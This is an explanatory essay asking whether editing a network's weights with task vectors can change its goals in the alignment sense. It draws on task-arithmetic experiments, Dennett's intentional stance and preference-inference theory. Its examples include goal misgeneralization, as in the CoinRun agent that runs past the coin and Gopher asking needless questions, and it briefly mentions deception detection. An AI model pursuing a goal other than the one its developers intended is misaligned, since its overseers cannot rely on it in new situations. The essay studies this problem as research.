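# Does a "task" in task arithmetic correspond to a goal in the alignment sense?

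## What do "task" and "goal" mean, and how does weight arithmetic work?

Task arithmetic edits a neural network by adding and subtracting lists of numbers. An engineer trains a network a little further on a narrow job and records how much each of its internal numbers changed. Adding these changes to another copy of the network should make that copy better at the job, and subtracting them should make it worse. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), Song and Zheng count it among the techniques that made merging, the combination of several trained networks into one, a mainstream part of building language models.

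The edits often combine cleanly. If people can add and remove separate pieces of what a network has learned, perhaps they can do the same with its goals. An engineer could then replace a bad goal with a good one without changing the network's abilities. This would help with AI alignment, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests. Whether being able to edit tasks implies being able to edit goals depends on what the words "task" and "goal" mean, and weight-editing researchers and alignment researchers use them for different things.

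### Weights, fine-tuning and the task vector

A neural network uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output. During training, a loss function measures how bad the network's outputs are on a set of examples, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Developers usually train a network in two stages. Pre-training uses a very broad body of data and takes most of the computation. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and continues training on a smaller, narrower dataset, which typically changes the weights only slightly.

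Write θ_pre for the weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft for the weights after it. The task vector is the difference:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

The subtraction goes weight by weight, so τ is a list exactly as long as the network's own. (Some researchers also use "task vector" for a kind of activation vector, a pattern in the signals inside a running network, which is not the meaning here.) To edit a network with weights θ, one adds a scaled copy of the vector:

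θ_new = θ + λτ

The number λ sets the strength of the edit, and Ilharco and colleagues chose it by testing values on held-out data. With λ = 1 and θ = θ_pre, the formula gives back the fine-tuned network. The method needs networks of the same architecture so that their weights line up. In all their experiments, Ilharco and colleagues also used networks that shared one pre-trained starting point.

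A network with three weights is enough to show the operations. Let θ_pre = (1.0, 2.0, 0.5). Fine-tuning on handwritten digits changes the weights to (1.4, 2.0, 0.5), so τ_digits = (0.4, 0, 0). Fine-tuning a second copy on satellite photos produces (1.0, 1.7, 0.5), so τ_satellite = (0, −0.3, 0).

**Addition** sums the vectors. Here the sum is (0.4, −0.3, 0), so with λ = 1 the edited network has weights (1.4, 1.7, 0.5). It includes both changes, although nobody trained a network on both datasets.

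**Negation** subtracts a task vector. Subtracting τ_digits from θ_pre gives (0.6, 2.0, 0.5). This moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. If the pre-trained network could already read some digits, the edited one should read fewer. To check whether the subtraction damaged anything else, researchers measure performance on a control task that they hoped not to affect.

**Analogy** uses three vectors to estimate a fourth. When A is to B as C is to D, the estimate for D is τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A). One of the original examples uses photographs and sketches of animals. Suppose the vector is (0.3, 0.1, 0) for photographed dogs, (0.1, 0.5, 0) for photographed lions, and (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) for sketched dogs. Subtracting the photographed-dog vector from the photographed-lion vector gives (−0.2, 0.4, 0). Adding this to the sketched-dog vector gives (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), which estimates the vector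 for sketched lions without using any sketches of lions.

In the toy network, the digit edit and the satellite edit don't interfere because they change different weights. Real fine-tuning changes a great many weights at once, so it is less obvious why adding the edits should work. One reason it can work is that vectors from different tasks may barely overlap. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, Ilharco and colleagues found that these vectors are close to orthogonal, meaning that moving the weights along one hardly moves them along the other. The exceptions come from datasets that resemble one another, namely two of digits and one of traffic signs, and two of satellite images. Another reason is that the fine-tuned networks share a starting point, which Song and Zheng call the most important single factor. For the simplest kind of merging, which averages the weights of two networks,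 θ₁ and θ₂, they show that the loss of the merged network exceeds the average of the two networks' losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. This bound is small when fine-tuning has moved both networks only a little from the same starting point, because their weights are still close together.

According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), task arithmetic needs only one condition, weight disentanglement, which means that moving along one task's vector changes the network's outputs on that task's inputs but not on other tasks' inputs. In the toy case, this holds if the first weight matters only when the input is a digit and the second only when it is a satellite photograph. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) gives a similar, idealised explanation in which classifying cars and classifying digits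 rely on disjoint sets of features within the same layer. Real networks roughly meet the condition. CLIP comes close in a small region around its pre-trained weights, which is consistent with the observation that gentle fine-tuning and values of λ below 1 tend to work best.

So "modular" has a fairly precise meaning in this literature. It concerns which inputs an edit affects.

### What counts as a task

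Ilharco and colleagues define their central term in half a sentence: a task is "instantiated by a dataset and a loss function", the two things that fine-tuning needs. The definition is convenient, because anything one can fine-tune on becomes a task, and it cuts up the world differently from ordinary speech. Another of their analogies shows how. They wanted a network that could tell whether a Yelp review was positive or negative, without using any labelled Yelp reviews, and they built a vector for it out of three others:

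τ(Yelp, sentiment) = τ(Amazon, sentiment) + τ(Yelp, next words) − τ(Amazon, next words)

The formula contains four tasks. Judging Amazon reviews and judging Yelp reviews are separate tasks because the datasets differ, although most people would call that one job. Predicting the words of Yelp reviews is another task because it uses a different loss from judging them, even though the texts come from the same site. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) still describes a task this way, as a pair consisting of a domain and a subtask.

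The definition doesn't include an outcome that the network works towards, and neither does the original claim that "capabilities can be added or deleted in a modular and efficient manner". The merging survey also describes merging as a way to combine specialised capabilities. Treating these capabilities as goals goes beyond what the researchers claimed.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Alignment researchers distinguish the objective a system is trained on from the goal it ends up with. The standard illustration is a small experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which trains on a numerical reward instead of a loss on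 labelled examples. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

Then they moved the coin. On the new levels the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. It was still competent, but it was steering towards something other than the coin, and presumably had been all along. This combination is called goal misgeneralization. If the agent had got stuck or died on the new levels, that would have shown a loss of competence instead.

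The agent that ran to the end of the level might have learned either to move right or to move to the wall, and on ordinary levels the two look the same. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going, which favours "move right". The trained system's critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions just short of the wall. One training run had therefore produced two components directed at different things, neither of which was the coin.

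Suppose someone had made this agent by fine-tuning a general game-playing network, and had then computed τ. They would label the vector "collecting coins" because the reward was for coins, but adding it to another copy of the network would probably produce an agent that runs to the right. The name of a task vector describes how people trained the network, which does not by itself determine what the network now pursues. Small changes in the training data can also change what it pursues, even when the reward stays the same. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably.

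### Capability and goal as Shah and colleagues define them

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, wanted definitions of capability and goal that would apply to any learning system, with or without rewards. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task X in a setting Y if people can quickly tune it to do X well there, compared with teaching it X from scratch. They might tune it by finding the right prompt or by fine-tuning it on a little data. A model's behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing X in setting Y if that behaviour can be viewed as doing X well, with no further tuning. The goals consistent with a model's behaviour are therefore the capabilities it already displays without further tuning.

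Several goals can fit the same behaviour. In another game used by Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples for reward, avoids monsters, which reduce its reward, and can pick up shields against them. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. Its behaviour there fitted both "prefer shields while there are monsters" and "always prefer shields". The two goals implied different behaviour only in longer episodes, after the monsters were gone, and the agent's behaviour then fell somewhere between them. Shah and colleagues also state that their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue one.

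By the definition just given, task arithmetic often edits goals, but only in a weak sense. Suppose a network can label reviews after a little coaxing, and adding a task vector makes it label them straight away. Its behaviour is now consistent with a goal that it was not consistent with before. This sense is weak because it ties a goal to one setting, so a system can have one goal in training and another in testing. Shah and colleagues accept that there may be no unique objective to find.

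Alignment researchers worry about settings that nobody has tested, so they need a stricter meaning of "goal", namely an outcome that the trained system itself steers towards, across situations and by varying means. Psychologists draw a similar line between goals and habits. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe experiments in which the experimenter moves the water in a maze. A rat that stops running to the old place after very little new training gives evidence of a goal, while one that keeps running there has a habit. From here on, "goal" without qualification has this meaning.

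### Four things that share two words

Another example from Shah and colleagues involves no training. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, two values were unknown, and the computer asked the user for them before answering. The prompt told the model to give the value of the expression once it knew all the variables. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied, "What's 6?" It behaved as though the point were to ask the user at least one question.

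Between them, Gopher and the coin agent separate four things that people call a task or a goal.

| What the word may refer to | The coin agent | Gopher doing sums |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset with its loss or reward | Levels with the coin at the right-hand end; 10 points for reaching it | None; the ten dialogues were in the prompt |
| A skill | Clearing obstacles, dodging enemies | Arithmetic, asking for missing values |
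| An instructed outcome | None; the agent takes no instructions | Give the value once all variables are known |
| What the system itself pursues, as far as behaviour shows | Moving right | Asking at least one question, then answering |

Task arithmetic operates on the first row. Gopher's weights never changed, so its task vector τ is zero, yet the model behaved as if it had an unintended goal. The rows can change independently. For example, researchers can alter the dataset while keeping the skill, or alter the instruction while keeping the weights.

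Editing can also change a system's behaviour in ways that the table leaves out, without changing its goal. It can change the system's beliefs about its situation. Someone who wants to catch a train, for example, will walk to the wrong platform if they misread the timetable. Editing can also change the output mapping, which is the rule that turns what the system has recognised into an answer or an action. A network with a faulty output mapping might sort reviews perfectly but print the two labels the wrong way round.

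### Is a goal a description or a part?

The fourth row is the one that matters for alignment. There are two broad views of what could make an entry in it true.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the first. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considered how to play against a chess computer. Tracing its circuits is hopeless, and its program may be too complicated to follow, so the practical course is to assume that it has certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and certain information, and to work out its most reasonable move. He called this the intentional stance. Someone who adopts it need not claim that the machine really has desires, only that ascribing them predicts its moves. In *True Believers* (1981), he went further and held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. A lectern does not qualify, because ascribing to it a desire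 to stay where it is predicts nothing that we did not already know. He denied that this makes goals a matter of taste, because whether the stance works is an objective fact, even though anyone is free to adopt it or not.

Dennett's remarks on thermostats are relevant to model editing. If a thermostat's control mechanism is connected to other sensors and machinery, it will regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "goal" changes while the mechanism stays the same. Dennett thought such substitutions get harder as a system gains more ways of sensing and acting, because fewer interpretations still fit everything it does. If he was right, an easy swap of goals in a simple network is weak evidence that goals can be swapped as easily in a network that senses and acts in many more ways.

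On the second view, a goal is a state inside the system that guides what it does. Ngo and colleagues define planning towards internally represented goals as consistently selecting behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned parts. One represents the current state of the world, one predicts how the world will change after an action, and one estimates reward. To act, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, scores the results with the reward part, and refines its plan. The reward part can be said to hold the goal, provided that it really represents outcomes, while the agent's competence lies mostly in the rest of the system. If the reward part is wrong, improving the predictions can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more effectively for the wrong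 thing. Most language models and many game-playing agents have no such separate parts, and Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question whether a single network trained without them plans towards internal goals at all.

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) contrasts representationalists, who hold that believing something means having a representation of it that plays the right role in the mind, with dispositionalists and interpretationists, who start from patterns of actual and possible behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) also applies the division to desire. Neither side has to decide first whether an AI system has a mind. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that crediting such systems with goals is less controversial than crediting them with beliefs, and allows that even a thermostat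 has a goal of sorts.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that neither watching a system's behavior nor probing its internal states settles how finely to specify its goal. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal may be that piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger. The paper concludes that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. That seems too strong for the purpose here. To judge an edit, one needs to compare a few stated candidates before and after it, as the permeable wall did for "right" and "wall", and this can be done without settling the system's exact goal.

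Whether an edit counts as changing a goal depends on which view we take. On Dennett's view, it does if a different goal now best predicts the system's behavior across a wide range of situations. On the internal view, the edit must have changed whatever ranks the outcomes. Rewiring the thermostat changes its goal on Dennett's view, but arguably not on the internal view.

### The inference, step by step

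The reasoning from task arithmetic to swappable goals runs as follows.

1. Task vectors are modular: people can add and subtract them with little effect on other tasks.
2. Tasks are goals.
3. So goals are modular: people could remove or exchange one and leave the rest of the system as it was.

Step 1 has good support, at least for moderate edits to networks that start from the same pre-trained model. The problem is in step 2, where "task" changes meaning. In step 1 it means a dataset and a loss function, but step 3 follows only if it means something the system itself pursues. The coin agent shows that the two can differ even when the training reward is exactly what its designers intended. Step 2 does hold under the thin definition, which counts any displayed capability as a goal. Step 3 then claims only that people can add and remove displayed capabilities, which is roughly what Ilharco and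 colleagues wrote.

"Modular" shifts as well, and this is easier to miss. Step 1 is about inputs: the digit edit leaves satellite photographs alone. Step 3 is about separating what a system aims at from its means of getting there. A goal in the strict sense shows itself across many situations, including ones far from the fine-tuning data, whereas a perfectly disentangled task vector would change nothing outside its own dataset's inputs. The better a vector fits the technical ideal, the less it looks like an edit to a general goal. (A goal confined to one kind of input is conceivable, so this is a reason for doubt and no more.)

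PlaNet comes close to having a goal that one could swap for another, and some task vectors may turn out to carry goals, for reasons unrelated to the word "task". Even then, we would need separate evidence that adding the vectors combines the goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that wants to reach a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. If the rat averages the best routes for the two goals, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones, but if it combines the goals first and then finds the best route, it collects all three. Summing two vectors that each produced goal-directed behaviour could yield something like the averaged route, so a test of the sum would have to check whether the system pursues the combined goal.

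## What did the original classification, sentiment and toxicity edits change?

Ilharco and colleagues tested task arithmetic on image classifiers, a text model that classified the sentiment of reviews, and a language model that sometimes produced toxic text. Each edit changed a score, which can happen because the network gained or lost a skill, because it now gives a different answer for something it still recognises, or because it pursues a different goal.

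### Subtracting eight image tasks from CLIP

To classify an image, CLIP turns it into a list of numbers with an image encoder, does the same to each candidate label with a text encoder, and picks the label whose list best matches the image's. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP on eight datasets covering cars, textures, traffic signs, scenes, two kinds of satellite image, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN). They kept the labels' lists fixed, so fine-tuning changed only the image encoder.

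They then subtracted each task vector from the pre-trained network, one at a time. The control task was ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals, and for each vector they chose the largest λ that kept at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. On the largest model, ViT-L/14, mean accuracy on the eight target tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. The ImageNet loss is small partly because they chose λ to limit it, so the experiment shows how much target accuracy one can remove within that limit. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered target accuracy by only about four points. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) repeated the experiment in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* and got nearly the same target accuracy, 18.0%.

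The effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 68.3% to 50.8% on scenes and from 77.8% to 32.0% on cars, but from 76.4% to 2.69% on handwritten digits. While Ilharco and colleagues suspected that scenes and cars were hard to remove because ImageNet contains similar pictures, leaving the overlapping classes out of the control task made little difference. They did find that subtraction removed more accuracy where fine-tuning had added more, and concluded that it works less well when a model already strongly shows the behaviour one wants to remove. If the same held for goals, the ones a system already pursues most reliably would be the hardest to subtract.

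In most of these cases, the simplest description is that the network got worse at a skill. One additional test by Ilharco and colleagues is harder to classify. They took pictures of scenes, wrote the name of a different scene across each one, and fine-tuned CLIP to report the written words instead of the background. Subtracting the resulting task vector greatly reduced accuracy at reporting the words, especially in the larger models. CLIP can recognise scenes as well as read, so the edited network may have lost some of its ability to read, or it may have gone back to naming the background. Scoring its answers against the backgrounds would help distinguish these explanations, but they report only the accuracy on the words and on ImageNet.

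### A score too low for ignorance

The MNIST result is odd, because 2.69% is worse than a network could do by ignoring the picture.

If a network gives the same answer to every image, its accuracy is that class's share of the test set, so it can't be lower than the share of the rarest class. The expected accuracy of random guessing can't be lower than this either. If the network guesses class c with frequency q_c, and class c makes up a share p_c of the images, its expected accuracy is the sum of q_c × p_c over all classes, which is a weighted average of the class shares.

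Three of the eight datasets have ten classes each. According to *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020), the rarest digit makes up about 9% of MNIST's test images and about 6% of SVHN's. The satellite dataset *EuroSAT* (2017) has 27,000 images, with 2,000 to 3,000 per class, so the rarest class makes up about 7.4%. The table compares these floors with the accuracies after negation.

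| Dataset | Floor for a network that ignores the image | ViT-B/32 (smallest) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 9% | 16.7% | 9.55% | 2.69% |
| SVHN | about 6% | 7.65% | 6.43% | 6.71% |
| EuroSAT | about 7.4% | 13.6% | 12.3% | 7.33% |

Only the 2.69% on MNIST is clearly below its floor. A network that called every house number a 0 would score about 7% on SVHN, so the SVHN scores are less unusual than they look against the 10% one might expect from ten classes. The 7.33% on EuroSAT is so close to the floor that a test split with slightly fewer images of the rarest class would explain it. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, 2.69% means 269 correct answers, while a network that ignored the images should get about 900 or more. The edited network's answers must therefore still have depended on which digit was in the picture, in a way that made them wrong. Ilharco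 and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, which is an inference from their per-dataset scores and the published class sizes.

A later result supports this inference, which would be fragile if it rested on one model and one dataset. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* repeats the negation experiment on the same eight datasets, with a variant of fine-tuning designed to keep tasks apart and a looser limit on the damage to ImageNet accuracy. The lowest mean accuracy it reports for ViT-L/14 is 1.86%. The eight scores therefore add up to 14.9 percentage points, while the three floors in the table add up to more than 22. Even if the network got every car, texture, sign and scene wrong, it must have scored below the floor on at least one of the other three datasets. The paper describes subtraction as an "undo" operation that cleanly removes the capability, but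 this is hard to reconcile with a network that does worse than it would without the capability.

The way fine-tuning works suggests an explanation. The loss here is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that gives each of ten digits a probability of 1/10 has a loss of about 2.3. If it gives the correct digit a probability of 1/1000, the loss is 6.9, so the loss keeps rising as the network goes from random guessing to being confidently wrong. According to *Model Merging* (2026), a task vector from a short fine-tuning run approximately follows the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Subtracting it should therefore raise the loss, and nothing stops the increase at the level of random guessing. Ilharco and colleagues also trained networks to increase the loss directly, a method called gradient ascent. On ViT-B/16, this reduced MNIST accuracy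 to 0.04% but also eliminated nearly all the accuracy on ImageNet.

The edited network may have retained very little information about digits, because avoiding the right answer takes less information than giving it. A network that could only tell round digits from straight ones, and always answered from the wrong group, would score zero. At the other extreme, the image encoder may have separated the digits as well as before but placed each one next to the wrong label, which would change the output mapping and leave the skill intact. One could test this by checking whether each digit consistently gets the same wrong label, or by training a new classifier on the image encoder's output and measuring its accuracy.

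The rising loss explains the score below the floor without supposing that the network wants anything, though a system that recognised digits and wanted to misreport them would also score below the floor. CLIP had no opportunity to show a goal in these tests, because it received one picture and returned one label, and its answer did not affect what it saw next.

### Specialists, reviews and "something"

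When Ilharco and colleagues added vectors instead, they compared the combined network with specialists, each fine-tuned on a single task. Adding two of the image vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. Adding all eight kept 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for a network trained on all eight datasets together. They also combined pairs of T5 text models that other people had fine-tuned and published, for jobs such as summarising news and answering questions, and kept 96.7%. These results are good evidence that adding weights can combine skills, or at least their displayed performance.

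Adding two vectors with λ = 0.5 is the same as averaging the weights of the two specialists. The accuracy of the averaged network closely tracked that of running both specialists separately and averaging their outputs, with a correlation of 0.99, which suggests that adding the vectors works much like averaging the outputs. Averaging is harmless when a digit specialist and a satellite specialist are given a digit, because the satellite specialist is unlikely to favour a particular wrong answer. It would do more harm with two goals that call for different actions in the same situation, as with the averaged route of Abel and Ho's rat.

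The sentiment analogy adapted a vector for judging Amazon reviews to Yelp, and it improved accuracy only slightly. With the medium-sized T5 model, accuracy on Yelp was 93.0%, compared with 92.3% for the model fine-tuned only on labelled Amazon reviews and 93.4% for one fine-tuned on labelled Yelp reviews. Across three model sizes and both directions, the analogy gained between 0.1 and 1.9 points over the model trained on the other site. So most of the performance came from the labelled reviews, and the two word-prediction vectors adjusted slightly for the kind of text. The edit did not change the two possible answers or the rule for which one was correct.

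In another analogy, which looks much more impressive, Ilharco and colleagues collected 50 pictures each of kings, queens, men and women, and tried to teach CLIP each category using only the other three. For kings, they used τ_queen + (τ_man − τ_woman). CLIP could already recognise kings, so they made the category artificially new by changing its correct label to "something". The unedited network never gave this label, so its accuracy was zero. After the edit, ViT-L/14 labelled 100% of the kings correctly and lost about one point on ImageNet.

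By design, then, much of what the network learned from the edit was an output mapping, namely which word to use. The edit may not have been specific to kings, because the network chose between "something" and ImageNet's 1,000 categories and would also have scored 100% by calling every portrait "something". Testing the king edit on pictures of queens would have shown whether the analogy isolated kings, but the published scores cover only the target category and ImageNet.

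### Weight disentanglement

Why does subtracting digits leave most other images alone? The standard explanation comes from Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues. They define a task as a set of inputs, a distribution that says how often each input occurs, and a target function that gives the right output for each one. A network f is weight disentangled if its output after any mixture of edits splits up as follows:

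f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; α_Tτ_T) + g₀(x)

Here x is the input, θ₀ is the pre-trained weights, and α_t is the strength of the edit for task t. The term g_t is zero for every input that doesn't belong to task t. The term g₀ represents the pre-trained behaviour and is zero for every input that belongs to a task. If x is a handwritten digit, only the term for digits remains.

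They measure how far a real network departs from this by applying two vectors together and counting how often the answers on each task's images differ from those with that task's vector alone. For CLIP, this error grows when the vectors are applied at strengths above 1. Pre-training seems to create the separation. Randomly initialised copies of ViT-B/32 averaged 48.5% on their own tasks after fine-tuning, but a network with the sum of their vectors scored 5.5%, about the same as an untrained one.

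Weight disentanglement describes where an edit changes a network's outputs. A lookup table with separate entries for each dataset would satisfy the formula, and nobody would say it has goals. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also point out that a network can be weight disentangled and still perform poorly on a task, so the formula doesn't require competence. The formula also assumes that the tasks' inputs don't overlap, so it doesn't cover replacing a system's goal, where the aim is to make the system act differently in the same situations as before.

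The near-orthogonality of task vectors is no better as evidence about goals. ViT-L/14 has over 340 million weights, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of around 0.00005, so almost any two unrelated vectors would be close to orthogonal. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* approximates the change in output from a small edit as roughly τ · J(x), where τ is the task vector and J(x) lists how sensitive the output for input x is to each weight. The satellite edit doesn't disturb digits because its vector is orthogonal to these sensitivities for pictures of digits. On this account, orthogonality within the weights themselves is a result of the network using separate features for separate tasks. Encouraging that orthogonality during fine-tuning still helped, raising the average accuracy of the eight-task sum on ViT-L/14 from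 84.1% to 88.2%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, study tasks that can conflict, using a one-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Each task is a yes-or-no question about one pattern, and the answer is yes if more pieces of the input match the pattern than match its opposite. A number α between −1 and 1 measures how similar the patterns of two tasks are. The edit adds the first task's vector and λ times the second's.

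They prove that the edited network does both tasks well if α is zero or positive and λ is at least about 1 − α. With α = 0.75, for example, about a quarter of the second vector is enough. If the patterns conflict (α < 0), they find no λ that works for both tasks. They also prove that an edit can remove the second task and keep the first if the tasks are unrelated and λ is zero or negative, or if the tasks conflict and λ is a suitable negative value. Removal gets harder the more closely the tasks are aligned.

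In these theorems, "removing" the second task only requires making the error on it large. Li and colleagues also tested this kind of edit on networks trained to say whether a coloured digit was odd or even. In the first dataset, 95% of the odd digits were red and 95% of the even ones were green. The second dataset had either random colours or the reverse pattern. After the edit meant to remove the second task, accuracy on it was 50.34% with random colours and 4.97% with reversed ones. Both count as successful unlearning, but 50% is chance on an odd-or-even question, while reversing every answer from the network with 4.97% accuracy would make it right 95% of the time.

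Colour may explain both numbers. A network that answered "odd" to red and "even" to green would score 50% with random colours, 5% with reversed colours and 95% on the first dataset. The edited networks scored 95.02% and 94.21% on that first dataset, which suggests that both relied on colour and that their "unlearned" scores differ because their test images differ. If so, the score on the removed task is weak evidence of whether the network could still tell odd digits from even ones by shape.

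*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (October 2026) extends addition and negation to networks with different architectures by using a shared set of probe inputs to measure the effect of fine-tuning. None of these theories requires a network to have a goal, so their success is not evidence that it has one.

### Is lower toxicity a change of disposition?

The toxicity experiment offers the best case that one of the original edits changed something like a goal. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on online comments with high toxicity scores, after which 57% of its output was toxic. They then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. In samples of 1,000 texts generated from the opening "I don't care if this is controversial", the share that an automatic classifier rated toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure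 of how poorly it predicts text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9, though here too they had chosen λ to keep the increase within 0.5. Subtracting a random vector changed neither number. The effect was weaker in smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, the toxic share fell from 3.7% to 2.5%.

One can argue that the toxicity edit changed GPT-2's disposition. Before the edit, the model could write both abusive and civil text. Afterwards it was about as fluent but produced abuse less often. If a person stopped insulting people but spoke just as well, we would say that their character had changed, not their skill. The change also extended beyond the inputs used in fine-tuning. The model's output was less toxic on a separate collection of prompts, scored by a different classifier, although much toxicity remained on the hardest prompts. A perfectly disentangled vector would have changed the model's behaviour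 only on toxic comments, so this edit seems to have altered a more general tendency.

I find this fairly persuasive as a case for a changed tendency, but not for a changed goal.

Perplexity on Wikipedia articles measures how well the model can still predict encyclopedic prose, which contains little abuse. A model that had lost much of its ability to write insults could produce the same two numbers. In an extreme case, gradient ascent reduced toxic output to zero by leaving the model unable to produce language at all. Even a real tendency to avoid abusive wording need not involve steering towards any outcome. Fine-tuning on toxic comments makes similar strings of words more probable, and subtracting the vector may only have made them less probable.

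Several measurements that Ilharco and colleagues don't report would narrow this down:

- **Perplexity on toxic text.** If the edited model predicts abusive comments much worse than before, it has probably lost some of the skill of writing them.
- **Recognising toxicity.** A model that can still sort toxic comments from civil ones has kept the relevant knowledge, whatever it tends to write.
- **Abuse on request.** If a prompt containing a few abusive examples brings the old rate back, the ability survived and the edit mainly changed the default.
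- **Cruelty in polite words.** A model that had come to avoid hurting its readers should also write fewer courteous but vicious remarks, which a toxicity classifier may miss. If only the swearing and slurs disappear, the edit changed a style.

The last of these comes closest to testing for a goal, because subtracting a goal should affect the different ways of reaching an outcome all at once. The model should still be able to use each of them for something else.

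## Can behaviour alone show whether an edit changed a goal or a competence?

The measurements that would narrow down what the toxicity edit changed are all records of behaviour. Even someone who knew exactly what a system would do in every situation, before and after an edit, would need an assumption about how well the system pursues its goals to say whether the edit had changed one.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

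Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how a machine could work out what people want by watching them. In their model, a person's policy π lists the action they take in each situation. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner p, which includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes, turns the reward function into the policy, so that p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and tries to recover the planner–reward pair (p, R).

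"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p (a function from rewards to policies) with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward. A chess player who wins every game might therefore want to win, want to lose, or care only about keeping the bishops on the board, depending on how the player turns goals into moves.

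That planner is easy to dismiss, because it makes no connection between what the player wants and what the player does. Reversing both halves of a sensible description gives something harder to dismiss. Given a planner p, define a planner −p that flips the sign of every reward and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A strong player who wants to win makes the same moves in every position as a player who wants to lose but is systematically wrong about how to lose.

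Preferring the simplest description that fits the behaviour doesn't rule out implausible descriptions or distinguish a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a fitting pair can also produce the policy by applying p to R, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a program that already has the policy needs only a few more instructions to build some implausible pairs, so such pairs are among the simplest that fit. One combines the planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and uses a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward. The reversed pair (−p, −R) is also only two minus signs longer than (p, R).

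All this assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the pair most people would accept for a human being is much more complicated than the silly ones, because human biases take so long to describe. That argument is weaker for a small artificial agent, which might have a short and accurate description. Even then, the right pair would at best be as simple as the silly ones.

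People regularly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what sensible behaviour looks like, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone.

### Two readings of every edit

Let π₀ and π₁ be a system's policies before and after an edit, and suppose everyone accepts the pair (p, R) as a description of π₀. Someone who says the edit changed the system's competence keeps the reward R and replaces the planner with some p′ such that p′(R) = π₁. Such a planner always exists, by the one-line proof. Someone who says the edit changed the goal keeps the planner p and needs a reward R′ such that p(R′) = π₁.

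An edit can be read as a change of goal only if the old planner would produce the new policy, π₁, under some reward R′. If rewards may attach to actions, a planner that always picks the best action can produce any policy that has one action for each situation, because R′ can simply reward each action in π₁. If rewards may attach only to outcomes, such as reaching the cheese, there may be no R′ that produces π₁. The goal reading is therefore informative only if we specify in advance what kind of thing the goal may be about.

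CLIP's below-chance score on handwritten digits could result from either a broken mechanism for producing correct labels or a working mechanism for producing wrong ones.

An AI system's beliefs are a further unknown, and Armstrong and Mindermann's framework includes them in the planner. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers are often unsure of both a system's goals and its beliefs, so many different explanations can fit the same actions.

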